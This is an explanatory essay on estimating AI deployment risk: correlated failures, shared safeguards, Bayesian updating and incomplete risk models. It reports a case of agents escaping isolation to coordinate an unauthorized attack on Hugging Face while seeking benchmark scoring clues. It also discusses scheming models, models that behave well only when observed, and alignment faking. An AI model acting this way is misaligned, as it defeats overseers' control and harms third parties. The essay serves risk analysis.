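Suppose the invented company's model runs in 1,000 deployments, one for each customer, and an analyst gives each a 0.1% chance of a serious failure in the coming year. The expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.1%, or one. To estimate anything beyond that average, the analyst has to know how the failures are related.

If the deployments fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is:

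1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose a single fact about the model determines the outcome of all 1,000 deployments, and the analyst has a 0.1% credence that the fact is unfavorable. The probability of at least one failure is then only 0.1%, but if one deployment fails, all of them do.

A more realistic case lies between these extremes. The analyst has a 1% credence that the model has a flaw giving each deployment a 10% chance of failing, and expects no failures without it. Each deployment still has a 0.1% chance of failing (1% × 10%). If the flaw exists, the company should expect about 100 failures and is practically certain to have at least one, so the overall chance of at least one failure is about 1%.

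| | Independent failures | Possible shared flaw | One fact decides all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least 1 | 63% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least 10 | About 1 in 9 million | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of at least 500 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 0.1% |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence can therefore overstate or understate the risk. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, for example because one deployment helps someone release a dangerous pathogen, the assumption overstates the risk, by a factor of 63 with the possible shared flaw. If a catastrophe takes ten failures, it understates the risk by a factor of about 90,000. In this example, the assumption overstates the risk when a catastrophe takes four or fewer failures and understates it when it takes five or more.

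Timing matters too. A hundred failures spread evenly over a year would occur about twice a week, and the company could withdraw the model after the first few. Withdrawal would come too late if a common trigger, such as a particular date or a widely copied prompt, caused them all on the same day.

### How correlation widens the spread

If n deployments each fail with probability p, and any two have correlation r, the number of failures has this variance:

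variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance if the failures were independent. The bracket adds the covariance between each deployment and the other n − 1. If r is 0, the failures are uncorrelated, and if r is 1, the deployments either all fail or all survive.

With the possible shared flaw, two given deployments both fail with probability 1% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%. The correlation between them is:

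r = (0.0001 − 0.001²) / (0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 0.099

The bracket is then 1 + 999 × 0.099, or about 100, so the variance is about 100 times as large as it would be with independent failures, although the expected number of failures is the same. If a single fact decides whether all the deployments fail or none do, the variance is 1,000 times as large.

Even a tiny correlation matters in a large group. With r = 0.001, learning that one deployment had failed would raise the chance of failure for another only from 0.1% to 0.2%. Nobody would notice that by comparing two customers, but across 1,000 deployments the correlation doubles the variance in the number of failures.

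Banks face the same problem when they lend to many borrowers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes the standard regulatory model, in which every borrower's risk of default depends partly on one common factor. Regulators set a bank's capital by its losses at the 99.9th percentile rather than its average loss. A company that planned this way would prepare for five failures if failures were independent and for about 112 if a shared flaw were possible. If a single fact decided whether all the deployments failed, the company would prepare for none, because the disaster would have a chance of exactly 0.1% and so fall just beyond the 99.9th percentile.

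Adding customers does not spread the risk from a shared flaw. With a million independent deployments, the failure rate would almost certainly be between 0.09% and 0.11%. With the possible shared flaw, it would still be either zero or about 10%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* goes further, arguing that backup systems and after-the-fact detection do not reduce harm that is both shared and irreversible. It proposes taking the dangerous ability away from the agents or cutting the link between them. The argument is persuasive for failures that happen all at once. Detection is more useful when failures are spread over a year, because the company can still prevent later failures even if the first is irreversible.

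### What deployments have in common

Copies of one model share their weights, but deployments can also be linked in other ways.

| What they share | Deployments affected | Example of a joint failure |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | All copies of one model | A harmful disposition |
| Training method and data | Models trained in similar ways | Poisoned data that several developers use |
| Safeguards | All models behind the same filter | A prompt that gets past the filter everywhere |
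| Evaluators' mistakes | All models approved with the same test | A harmful behavior that the test always misses |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could affect several sectors. It adds that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, also considers events outside the models, such as a court ruling that increases many customers' liability at once.

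Some direct evidence on the size of r comes from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which tested pairs of AI agents on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the model mistral-small-24b, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one did, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. In a group of 1,000 deployments, that correlation would make the variance about 916 times as large as it would be if failures were independent.

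The correlation between real customers' deployments is probably lower than between the paired agents, because both agents in each pair worked on the same mission. Customers give their copies different jobs, and a job that one copy fails at may never come up for another.

Using a different model for the second agent significantly weakened the link, but choosing that model from a different company made no further measurable difference. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) similarly reports that, among AI agents in financial markets, sharing a provider did not predict correlated failures. Two highly capable models from different providers were more correlated than two weak models from the same provider. A customer who buys from two providers therefore shouldn't assume that the models will fail independently.

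Having different models write the software doesn't guarantee independence either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had coding agents based on 23 models write 48 versions of the same program. The versions had substantial failures in common, like the programs Littlewood and Rushby discussed, which were written by separate human teams.

Even with an exact value of r, the analyst could not work out how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something makes all 1,000 deployments fail together, and otherwise each fails independently with probability 0.09%. The expected number of failures is one and the variance is about 100, the same as with the possible shared flaw. But the chance of at least one failure is 59% instead of 1%, and the chance of at least ten is about 0.01% instead of 1%.

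For this reason Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against fitting a standard correlation model to failure data. They prove that if the model has the wrong form, collecting more data can narrow the range around the wrong answer. The safest alternative is to assume nothing about how failures are related, but the resulting range can be too wide to use. If the analyst knows only that each of 1,000 deployments has a 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It would be 100% if exactly one deployment were certain to fail, with each equally likely to be the one that does.

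Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow such ranges by measuring how often particular combinations of agents succeed or fail together. In a four-stage process, using 14 of these measurements instead of 10 raised the success rate they could guarantee from 25% to 41%. To do the same, a company would need to record how often each deployment failed and which deployments failed together.

### Copies that communicated

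In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined in a single attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack, most of them looking for clues about how the benchmark scored their work.

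The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on which agents are counted. About 58% of those that used the message board took part, as did over 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, but no more than a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched did. METR studied only agents that had used the board, so its figures cannot show how many copies would have attacked in isolation.

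About 95% of the attackers were copies of one internal research model, but their shared weights alone don't explain the attack. Participation among agents on the board was about 20% until one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, then rose rapidly to more than 90%, although the weights had not changed. One agent had found working passwords and shared them, others handed out assignments, and many reasoned that they should help their "peers."

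The agents also shared circumstances. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks were impossible to solve as intended, which gave many agents the same reason to look for a way to cheat.

The weights probably made some difference. Of the agents on the board whose transcripts METR received, 1,074 ran the internal model and 122 ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which supplied the other 5% or so of the attackers. These figures suggest that roughly 60% of the internal model's copies joined the attack, compared with about 30% of Sol's. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded and the two groups may have had different tasks or running times. For much of its analysis, METR also relied on AI agents, which it considered often unreliable.

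Communication can also increase the expected number of failures, which a shared flaw did not do in the 1,000-deployment example. Suppose the 0.1% covers only failures that start on their own, and each failing deployment causes half a further failure on average. The expected total is:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2

If each failure caused one or more others on average, this sum would have no limit, and only the number of deployments would stop the spread. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* adds that communicating agents can act together even if they run on different models, particularly if they rely on one another more under stress. An analyst therefore needs a separate input for whether deployments can influence one another.

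### Safeguards that fail together

Developers often use several safeguards in the hope that one will work if the others fail. Harm then requires every safeguard to fail, so assuming independence understates the risk if the safeguards tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 10%. The probability that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

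Even a much weaker link would make the first figure far too low. If there were a 1% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, like Littlewood and Rushby's common cause, the chance that they all fail would be at least 1%, which is 100 million times the figure that assumes independence.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI models with seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in what models can do, or models learning early in training to pretend to be aligned. Dung and Mai found that three techniques that take few resources to apply share almost all their weaknesses. The three are training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and training it under the supervision of a weaker model. All three depend on the same standard training process and on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce.

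Other combinations looked better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judge that each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses. Neither solves the problem that a model may behave differently in situations unlike its training, which threatened six of the seven techniques.

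Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their count of shared weaknesses doesn't measure how correlated the failures are. Two techniques that share six very unlikely weaknesses could fail together less often than two that share one likely weakness. To estimate the risk, an analyst would need a credence that each failure condition holds. Many of these conditions, such as whether a model learned to pretend during training, are unknown facts about the model, so a simulation should draw each of them once per run, as with under-elicitation in SaferAI's models.

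### Ten safety studies with one assumption

Different pieces of evidence for safety can fail together too. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan to have AI agents carry out much of the research on whether the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. It gives the example of ten papers that each present evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong, even if nobody made a mistake in any of them.

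Invented numbers show how large the effect can be. An analyst starts with a 10% credence that the model is scheming. Each study would always clear a model that isn't scheming, and would clear a scheming one half the time. If the studies are independent, ten clean results reduce the credence to about 0.01%:

(0.10 × 0.5¹⁰) / (0.10 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.90) ≈ 0.01%

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that any model would pass the studies if it is. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten is then 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2, or about 20%. After ten clean results, the analyst's credence in scheming should still be about 2%, roughly 200 times what it would be if the studies were independent. A hundred more clean results from studies based on the same theory would hardly reduce that credence, while one from a study that didn't depend on the theory would roughly halve it.

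Bowkis and colleagues trace the problem to three sources. AI researchers may share weights and training data, human reviewers may share biases, and studies may share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are hard to find because they don't appear in any pair of studies. For example, suppose someone tosses two fair coins and sets a third to heads if the first two match and tails if they don't. Any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the third. The variance formula would not capture this dependence because it uses only correlations between pairs.

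Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same problem, but they expect AI agents to make it worse by producing more studies with more errors in common. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a very low risk figure obtained by multiplying many results together. But they don't measure how strongly real safety studies are correlated, so an analyst can't use the argument to work out how much to raise the figure.

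### Pooling evidence from one model

Suppose the company's 1,000 deployments all run for the year without a serious failure. If the model had the flaw that gives each deployment a 10% chance of failing, the probability of this would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶. The record therefore practically rules out the flaw, just as a run of clean months would lower the analyst's credence in misalignment. But if every customer used the model to answer billing questions, the record would be little evidence about what the model would do if it controlled a computer network.

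The clean year is also much weaker evidence about other models trained by the same method. A thousand deployments of one model all test the same weights, so they count as only one test of what the method produces. Suppose the analyst starts by considering every possible share of flawed models equally likely. After finding one model free of the flaw, the analyst should still give the next model from a separate training run a one in three chance of having it. After finding 1,000 separately trained models free of the flaw, the analyst should put that chance at about 0.1%.

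The relevance of a clean record to a successor depends on what the company changes. If it keeps the same weights and uses, the whole record still applies. If it gives the model new uses, the record covers only situations like those the model has already faced. Further training weakens the evidence because even a small amount can create or remove misalignment, as the fine-tuning experiments showed.

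For a newly trained model, the main question is whether the training method or the random seed determines the outcome. Suppose an analyst gives these two possibilities equal credence and has a 10% credence that any one model will be misaligned. Tests then establish that the first model is aligned. A successor trained by the same method will also be aligned if the method determines the outcome, but still has a 10% chance of being misaligned if the seed does. The analyst's credence that the successor will be misaligned should therefore fall from 10% to 5%.

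This calculation assumes that a more capable successor doesn't make the old evidence irrelevant. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to manipulate how training changes its own weights. All the earlier studies that had assumed models couldn't do this would then fail together. If the analyst has a 20% credence that some new ability makes the old record worthless, the credence that the successor is misaligned should be:

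0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%

The company could lower that figure by testing the successor for such abilities before relying on its predecessor's record.

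## How estimates should move as time passes

The invented system with a long record and the company's possibly misaligned model both have a 2% chance of an incident in their first month. For the first system, 2% is a known monthly rate. For the second, it combines a 10% credence in a harmful disposition with a 20% monthly chance of an incident if the model has it. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one incident is no longer the same:

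Long record: 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 21.5%

Possible disposition: 0.10 × (1 − 0.8¹²) ≈ 9.3%

The expected number of incidents is 0.24 for both systems. The new model will probably have none, but if it has the disposition, it should have two or three in the year.

Suppose the year passes without an incident. Bayes' rule gives the analyst's new credence in the disposition. It divides the probability that the model has the disposition and stays clean by the total probability of a clean year:

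(0.10 × 0.8¹²) / (0.10 × 0.8¹² + 0.90 × 1) = 0.0069 / 0.9069 ≈ 0.8%

The chance of an incident in the next month is now 0.8% × 20%, or about 0.15%. For the system with the long record, it is still 2%, because the analyst already knew that system's rate and the clean year was due to chance.

A single incident would raise the analyst's credence that the model is misaligned to 100%, and the chance of another incident in the following month to 20%, because in this example only a misaligned model has incidents of this kind. The other system's chance would stay at 2% after an incident.

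The table shows the estimates after different numbers of clean months. The last column changes one assumption, so that the disposition causes an incident in only 1% of months.

| Clean months | Long record: chance next month | Possible disposition: chance next month | Credence, if it shows in 20% of months | Credence, if it shows in 1% of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 10% | 10% |
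| 1 | 2% | 1.6% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| 12 | 2% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 9.0% |

A disposition that appears in 1% of months has an 89% chance of staying hidden for a year, so a year without seeing it is very weak evidence that the disposition is absent. To bring the credence below 1%, the analyst would need 11 months without seeing it if it appears in 20% of months, and almost 20 years if it appears in 1%.

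If a misaligned model behaves well whenever anyone is observing it, clean observation is equally likely whether or not the model is misaligned, so the credence stays at 10% however many clean months pass. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of misalignment to expect might put half of the 10% on a disposition that shows in 20% of observed months and half on one that never shows under observation. After a clean year, the total credence in misalignment is about 5.6%, nearly all of it on the hidden kind, and further clean months cannot bring it below about 5.3%. To reduce it further, the company would need a different sort of evidence, such as a test that the model cannot distinguish from unobserved use.

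### Why an unknown rate appears to fall

The falling estimate for the new model is an example of a general result. Suppose a system has incidents at a constant rate λ, which the analyst doesn't know. The chance of getting through a period t without an incident is an average over the possible rates, and it is never lower than the chance calculated from the average rate:

average of e^(−λt) ≥ e^(−(average λ) × t)

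The two sides are equal only if the analyst is certain of the rate. Otherwise, the low rates raise the chance of long survival more than the high rates lower it. Each month without a catastrophe is also evidence for the low rates, so the apparent hazard, which is the rate the analyst should expect from now on, falls as these months accumulate.

The gamma distribution used earlier for misuse attempts gives simple formulas. If the analyst's credence about the rate follows a gamma distribution with parameters a and b, then:

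chance of no incident by time t = (b / (b + t))ᵃ

apparent hazard after a clean period t = a / (b + t)

The table compares three analysts who all begin with an average rate of 2% a month but differ in how sure they are.

| Belief about the monthly rate | Apparent hazard after 1 clean year | After 5 clean years | Chance of 5 clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2% | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| a = 1, b = 50 | 1.6% | 0.9% | 45% |
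| a = 0.1, b = 5 | 0.6% | 0.15% | 77% |

The less an analyst knows at the start, the faster the estimate should fall. It falls because the analyst learns more about the system's rate, which stays constant, so the system is no safer than before. A company whose estimated risk falls by two thirds in a year should therefore not credit its safety team for the drop unless something else has changed.

Under the same formulas, if a = 1 and the clean record is much longer than b, the chance of another clean period of the same length is about 50%. Ten clean years would then give roughly even odds of ten more. An analyst who wants 99% confidence that the next ten years will be clean needs reasons beyond that ten-year record to expect a low rate.

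### What failure-free operation can support

If an assessor of safety software starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely and then sees a program handle 4,602 demands without failing, the assessor can be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) uses this example and notes that the calculation assumes that test demands arise as they would in real operation and that testers recognize every failure. Both assumptions are doubtful for an AI model that may notice a test or do harm that nobody detects.

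Choosing a starting belief is also difficult, because few assessors can give a credence for every possible failure rate, and a convenient curve may contain assumptions they would reject. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only one or two beliefs. Among the starting distributions that fit those beliefs, the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

Bishop and colleagues begin with an assessor who is 99% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. Before any testing, the worst case puts the 99% exactly on one in 2,000 and the remaining 1% on certain failure. The chance of failure on the next demand is then:

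0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 1.05%

The bound is more than 20 times the rate the assessor was confident of, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. It falls to 0.057% after only 50 demands without a failure, because a program that always failed would have failed at once. But the bound cannot fall below 0.05%, however long the program runs, because the assessor has given no reason to think the rate is lower than one in 2,000.

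If the assessor also has some credence that the program has no faults, the bound can fall as far as the evidence allows. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) considers an assessor with a 50% credence that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in its operating environment. The assessor also has a 1% credence that it fails on more than one demand in 1,000, and the remaining 49% is on failure rates in between. The first two rows of the table show what that assessor should believe after a run of demands without a failure. In the third row, the assessor rules out the rates in between, so the other 50% is all on a failure rate of one demand in 1,000.

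| Belief about an imperfect program | After 1,000 clean demands | After 10,000 | After 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case: the rate may be just above zero | 50.3% | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Credence spread over all rates in a curve with one peak | 55.7% | 78.1% | 96.4% |
| The rate cannot be below 1 in 1,000 | 73.1% | 99.995% | Practically 100% |

In the worst case, 100,000 clean demands raise the credence in perfection by only half a percentage point, and even an infinite number would not raise it further, because a program with a failure rate close enough to zero would pass any test that a perfect one would. Zhao and colleagues call this result disappointing and argue that a reasonable assessor would not put 49% on a single point just above zero. But spreading that 49% over a smooth curve does not help by itself. The most pessimistic curves they tried were U-shaped, with peaks at a failure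 rate of zero and at certain failure, and left the credence in perfection at about 50.5% even after 100,000 clean demands. They consider such curves unreasonable too. The second row shows the most pessimistic curve they found with a single peak. They have not proved that it is the worst single-peaked curve, and they do not claim that the starting numbers are realistic.

The 10% credence in the company's example belongs in the third row. It fell quickly because the analyst allowed for only two incident rates, zero and 20% of months. Anyone who reports a steep fall in the credence that a model is misaligned should state which rates of misbehavior the calculation excluded at the start.

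Which starting belief is pessimistic also depends on the question. Rates just above zero are harmless for the chance of failure on the next demand, but they are the worst case for the credence in perfection. The question matters in the same way for a disposition that shows in 1% of months. After a clean year, the analyst's credence in it is still 9%, but the chance of an incident in the next month is only 0.09%. If conditions stay the same, the company can be fairly relaxed about the coming month while remaining unsure about the disposition. If it gives the model new tasks or more freedom, the 9% matters again, because the 1% rate described the old conditions.

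Failure-free operation is therefore most useful when combined with other evidence. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply the conservative method to self-driving cars. Like aircraft, these cars might need more testing than is feasible to demonstrate a very low failure rate. They find that prior knowledge can help substantially if the car's design gives strong reasons to expect safety before road testing begins. Few AI developers could yet offer such strong reasons for their models.

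### The rule against foreseeable drift

The analyst at the company can predict how the credence in misalignment will probably change. There is a 98% chance that the first month will be clean and the credence will fall from 10% to about 8.2%. There is a 2% chance of an incident, which would raise it to 100%. The average of the two is the credence the analyst already has:

0.98 × 8.16% + 0.02 × 100% = 10%

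In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Carlsmith explains that for anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected future credence in a claim, averaged over everything that might happen, must equal the present credence. The direction of a change can still be predictable, as the clean month shows, because a likely small fall can balance an unlikely large rise.

The rule limits how likely a credence is to grow by a large factor. If someone with a credence of 10% thought there was a 60% chance of it later reaching 20%, those cases alone would contribute 12% to the average, which is already more than the current 10%. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow x-fold is at most 1/x. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never raising that estimate to 10%.

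Carlsmith gives an example of how people break the rule. Writing before GPT-6 existed, he imagines someone who is 80% sure that it will be "scary smart". This person estimates the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for an overall 18%. On actually meeting such a model, though, the person would be frightened into an estimate of 50%. If that later reaction is sound, the estimate today should be:

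0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

The model's arrival would be no surprise, so it cannot justify the jump. The person already had the information and failed to use it.

The argument depends on trusting the later reaction. Carlsmith notes that people with a fear of flying can predict that a crash will seem more likely once they board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. He generally trusts his future self about AI, since that self will have seen more. This trust is reasonable when the later judgment rests on new evidence, but less so when it comes from a vivid demonstration of something already known.

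Worry can also rise predictably without any mistake. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see the sign and the risk will fall to zero. Someone who thinks advanced AI is probable but catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position, and become more worried as the AI arrives on schedule. But the likely rise is small. The missing sign alone would not justify raising the estimate from 8% to 50%.

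Carlsmith applies the rule to his own estimate, which rose from 5% to more than 10%. When it was 5%, he should have considered such a rise less than 50% likely. He suspects that the first number was too low. In such a case, he recommends admitting the error and moving to the better estimate at once, because moving slowly to look consistent would prolong the mistake.

### What a good record looks like

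How an estimate should move over time depends on what it is about. An estimate of a known chance, such as the 2% from the long record, should stay the same. A credence in a fixed fact should change with the evidence and end near 0 or 1 if informative evidence keeps arriving. *Divisible Updating* lists this convergence among the properties of Bayesian beliefs, provided the person's model of the evidence is correct. If a credence in misalignment stays at 10% for years, that suggests either that the evidence is uninformative, as when a model behaves well under observation, or that the analyst is ignoring it.

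A forecast with a deadline changes as time passes, even when the underlying chance is known. At the start of the year, the system with the long record had a 21.5% chance of an incident by December. After six months without an incident, the chance is 11.4%, because only six months remain. The forecaster has learned nothing new about the system, though a reader who sees the forecast fall might think otherwise.

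Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn the rule about expected credence into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence the forecaster saw. They compare two quantities, where p is the credence in a yes-or-no claim:

movement = sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest when an estimate is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, the expected movement in the estimate equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. People who keep changing their estimates without becoming more certain have moved them too much, and those who become certain with hardly any movement have usually moved them too little.

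One of their examples uses two tosses of a fair coin. Before the first toss, the credence that both will land heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. After the second toss, the answer is known and the uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement should also be 3/16.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
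| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The four results are equally likely, and their average movement is 12/64, or 3/16.

The proof takes two lines. If the credence moves from p to q, then movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is:

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average q equals p, so the right-hand side averages zero. The difference is positive if credences tend to drift back toward 50%, which happens when people overreact to news or forget what they knew.

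In a 2019 version of the paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events. The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. This tendency was partly a personal trait, since forecasters whose credences moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the pattern in the second. Prices on a large betting market moved only about 5% too much, and most of that excess disappeared once the researchers removed very small trades.

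The test is less useful for a single forecast about a rare disaster. During the company's clean year, the analyst's credence falls from 10% to 0.8% in small steps. The total movement is about 0.001, while uncertainty falls by 0.082, roughly 80 times as much. The analyst has made no mistake, because the movement that makes up the difference comes in the 9.3% of cases where an incident occurs and the credence jumps to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no test of this kind can show that a single calm series is mistaken, because a correct forecaster can produce one with high probability. A complacent analyst and a careful one may therefore have equally smooth records until something goes wrong, and telling them apart would take many forecasts, including some that ended badly.

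The test also tends to miss the kind of drift Carlsmith warns about. In one set of simulations, forecasters updated correctly but started at 60% when the right credence was 50%. With 100 series of forecasts, the movement test detected the error 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate. Checking whether the average change was zero detected it 52% of the time. An organization that reviews its own risk estimates should use both checks.

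Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A month without incidents is weak evidence about the company's model, while an incident is strong evidence. If AI risk analysts share this tendency, they will lower their credence in misalignment too quickly during quiet months and raise it too little after an incident, and both errors would leave the estimate too low.

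### New models, new attackers and near misses

All these calculations assume that the unknown quantity stays constant and that a month is either clean or not. Real deployments break both assumptions.

Companies replace their models often. If the random seed determines whether a model is misaligned, each replacement is a new draw and the credence returns to 10%. The table shows how this changes the company's chance of at least one incident in a year.

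| How often the company replaces the model | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
|---|---|
| Never | 9.3% |
| Every three months | 18.1% |
| Every month | 21.5% |

If the company replaces its model every month, it faces exactly the same risk as with the long-record system. Each model's disposition lasts only a month, so a clean month is no evidence about the next, and what was a fixed fact becomes a matter of chance. But if the training method determines the disposition, all the replacements share it and the annual chance stays at 9.3%. The pace of replacement therefore matters only to the extent that separate training runs can produce different dispositions.

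A credence that rises from 0.8% to 10% when a new model arrives does not violate the rule against foreseeable drift, because the claim is now about a different model.

Attackers change too. The formula for apparent hazard, a / (b + t), gives every past month the same weight, which is wrong if attackers have since found better methods. One simple remedy is to give each year half the weight of the year after it. An endless clean record then counts for no more than two years:

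1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2

For the analyst with a = 1 and b = 50, the apparent hazard can then never fall below 1 / (50 + 24), or about 1.4% a month. Halving is arbitrary, and a sudden change, such as the release of a much more capable model, might justify discarding the old record altogether. If the analyst expects attackers to improve, the forecast for next year should already include that improvement, so a rise that matches the forecast is no reason to revise it.

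Near misses are evidence that a count of incidents leaves out. Suppose that in months without an incident, a misaligned model makes a harmful attempt that a safeguard blocks 40% of the time, while an aligned model sets off the same alarm by accident 5% of the time. The company has a year with no incidents but four months with alarms. Each month with an alarm multiplies the odds of misalignment by 40/5, and each month without one multiplies them by 60/95. The odds started at 1 to 9, so after the year they are:

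(1/9) × 0.8¹² × (40/5)⁴ × (60/95)⁸ ≈ 0.79

That is a credence of about 44%. An analyst who counted only incidents would have reported 0.8% for the same year. The blocked attempts should raise confidence in the safeguard but lower confidence in the model, and an analyst who records only twelve months without an incident misses the evidence about the model.

The absence of near misses must also count as evidence. After a year with no alarms, the same calculation gives a credence of about 0.003%, compared with 0.8% from incidents alone. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone say they would accept evidence for concern but only theoretical arguments for comfort, and he objects that evidence doesn't work that way. If an alarm would have raised the analyst's credence, a month without one must lower it, unless the model could have avoided setting off the alarm.

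## Pathways the model leaves out

Bayes' rule can only move credence among the possibilities an analyst has listed. The company's analyst divided all credence between an aligned model and a misaligned one, so no number of clean months or alarms could have raised the credence in a third source of harm.

The company's risk model covers misuse by customers and misalignment. If these scenarios don't overlap and the estimates for them are sound, their sum is a lower bound on the total:

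total expected harm = harm from listed pathways + harm from unlisted pathways

The last term cannot be negative, so adding a pathway can only raise the total. But both conditions can fail. If a misaligned model gives a criminal more help than he asked for, an analyst might count the same damage in both branches. An estimate can also be too high. Suppose an analyst estimates that misuse costs $10 million a year, but it really costs $6 million because customers defend themselves better than the analyst realized. If unlisted pathways cost another $2 million, the model's total is still too high even though it leaves them out.

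Lists of AI risks are usually very incomplete. Murray and colleagues started from standard lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack, which gave 560 possible combinations, and SaferAI built models for nine scenarios. Those nine probably cover far more than 9/560 of the risk, since the researchers chose them for their importance. Still, the researchers acknowledge giving up breadth for depth and leave estimating total risk to future work.

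Adding detail to a model can make it leave out more pathways. An expert who estimates how often government hackers break into a network can allow for methods that nobody has written down. Murray and colleagues note that once a modeler divides the break-in into specific techniques, the model will inevitably miss some real possibilities.

### Gaps that analysts know about

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about sources of risk that a model omits. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, revised 2017), which covers probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants, classifies completeness uncertainty as epistemic, along with doubt about a model's parameters and form.

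Analysts know about some of the gaps in their models. A model of a nuclear plant might leave out earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down, because nobody has analyzed them. Analysts may also leave out a cause they believe is negligible, or one they don't know how to model, such as the effect of a badly run organization. Other gaps exist because nobody has recognized the danger.

For a known gap, NRC accepts a bounding analysis showing that the omitted risk is too small to matter even under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose the company's analyst has not modeled theft of the AI model's weights. If the chance of theft is at most 1% a year and the harm at most $100 million, theft adds no more than $1 million to the $10 million of expected harm from misuse. If the bound were $50 million, the analyst would have to model theft properly.

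Nobody can put a bound on a danger they haven't thought of. The NRC relies on other protections, such as safety margins, to cover unknown gaps. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly recommend leaving an ample buffer in estimates of AI risk.

### Leak terms

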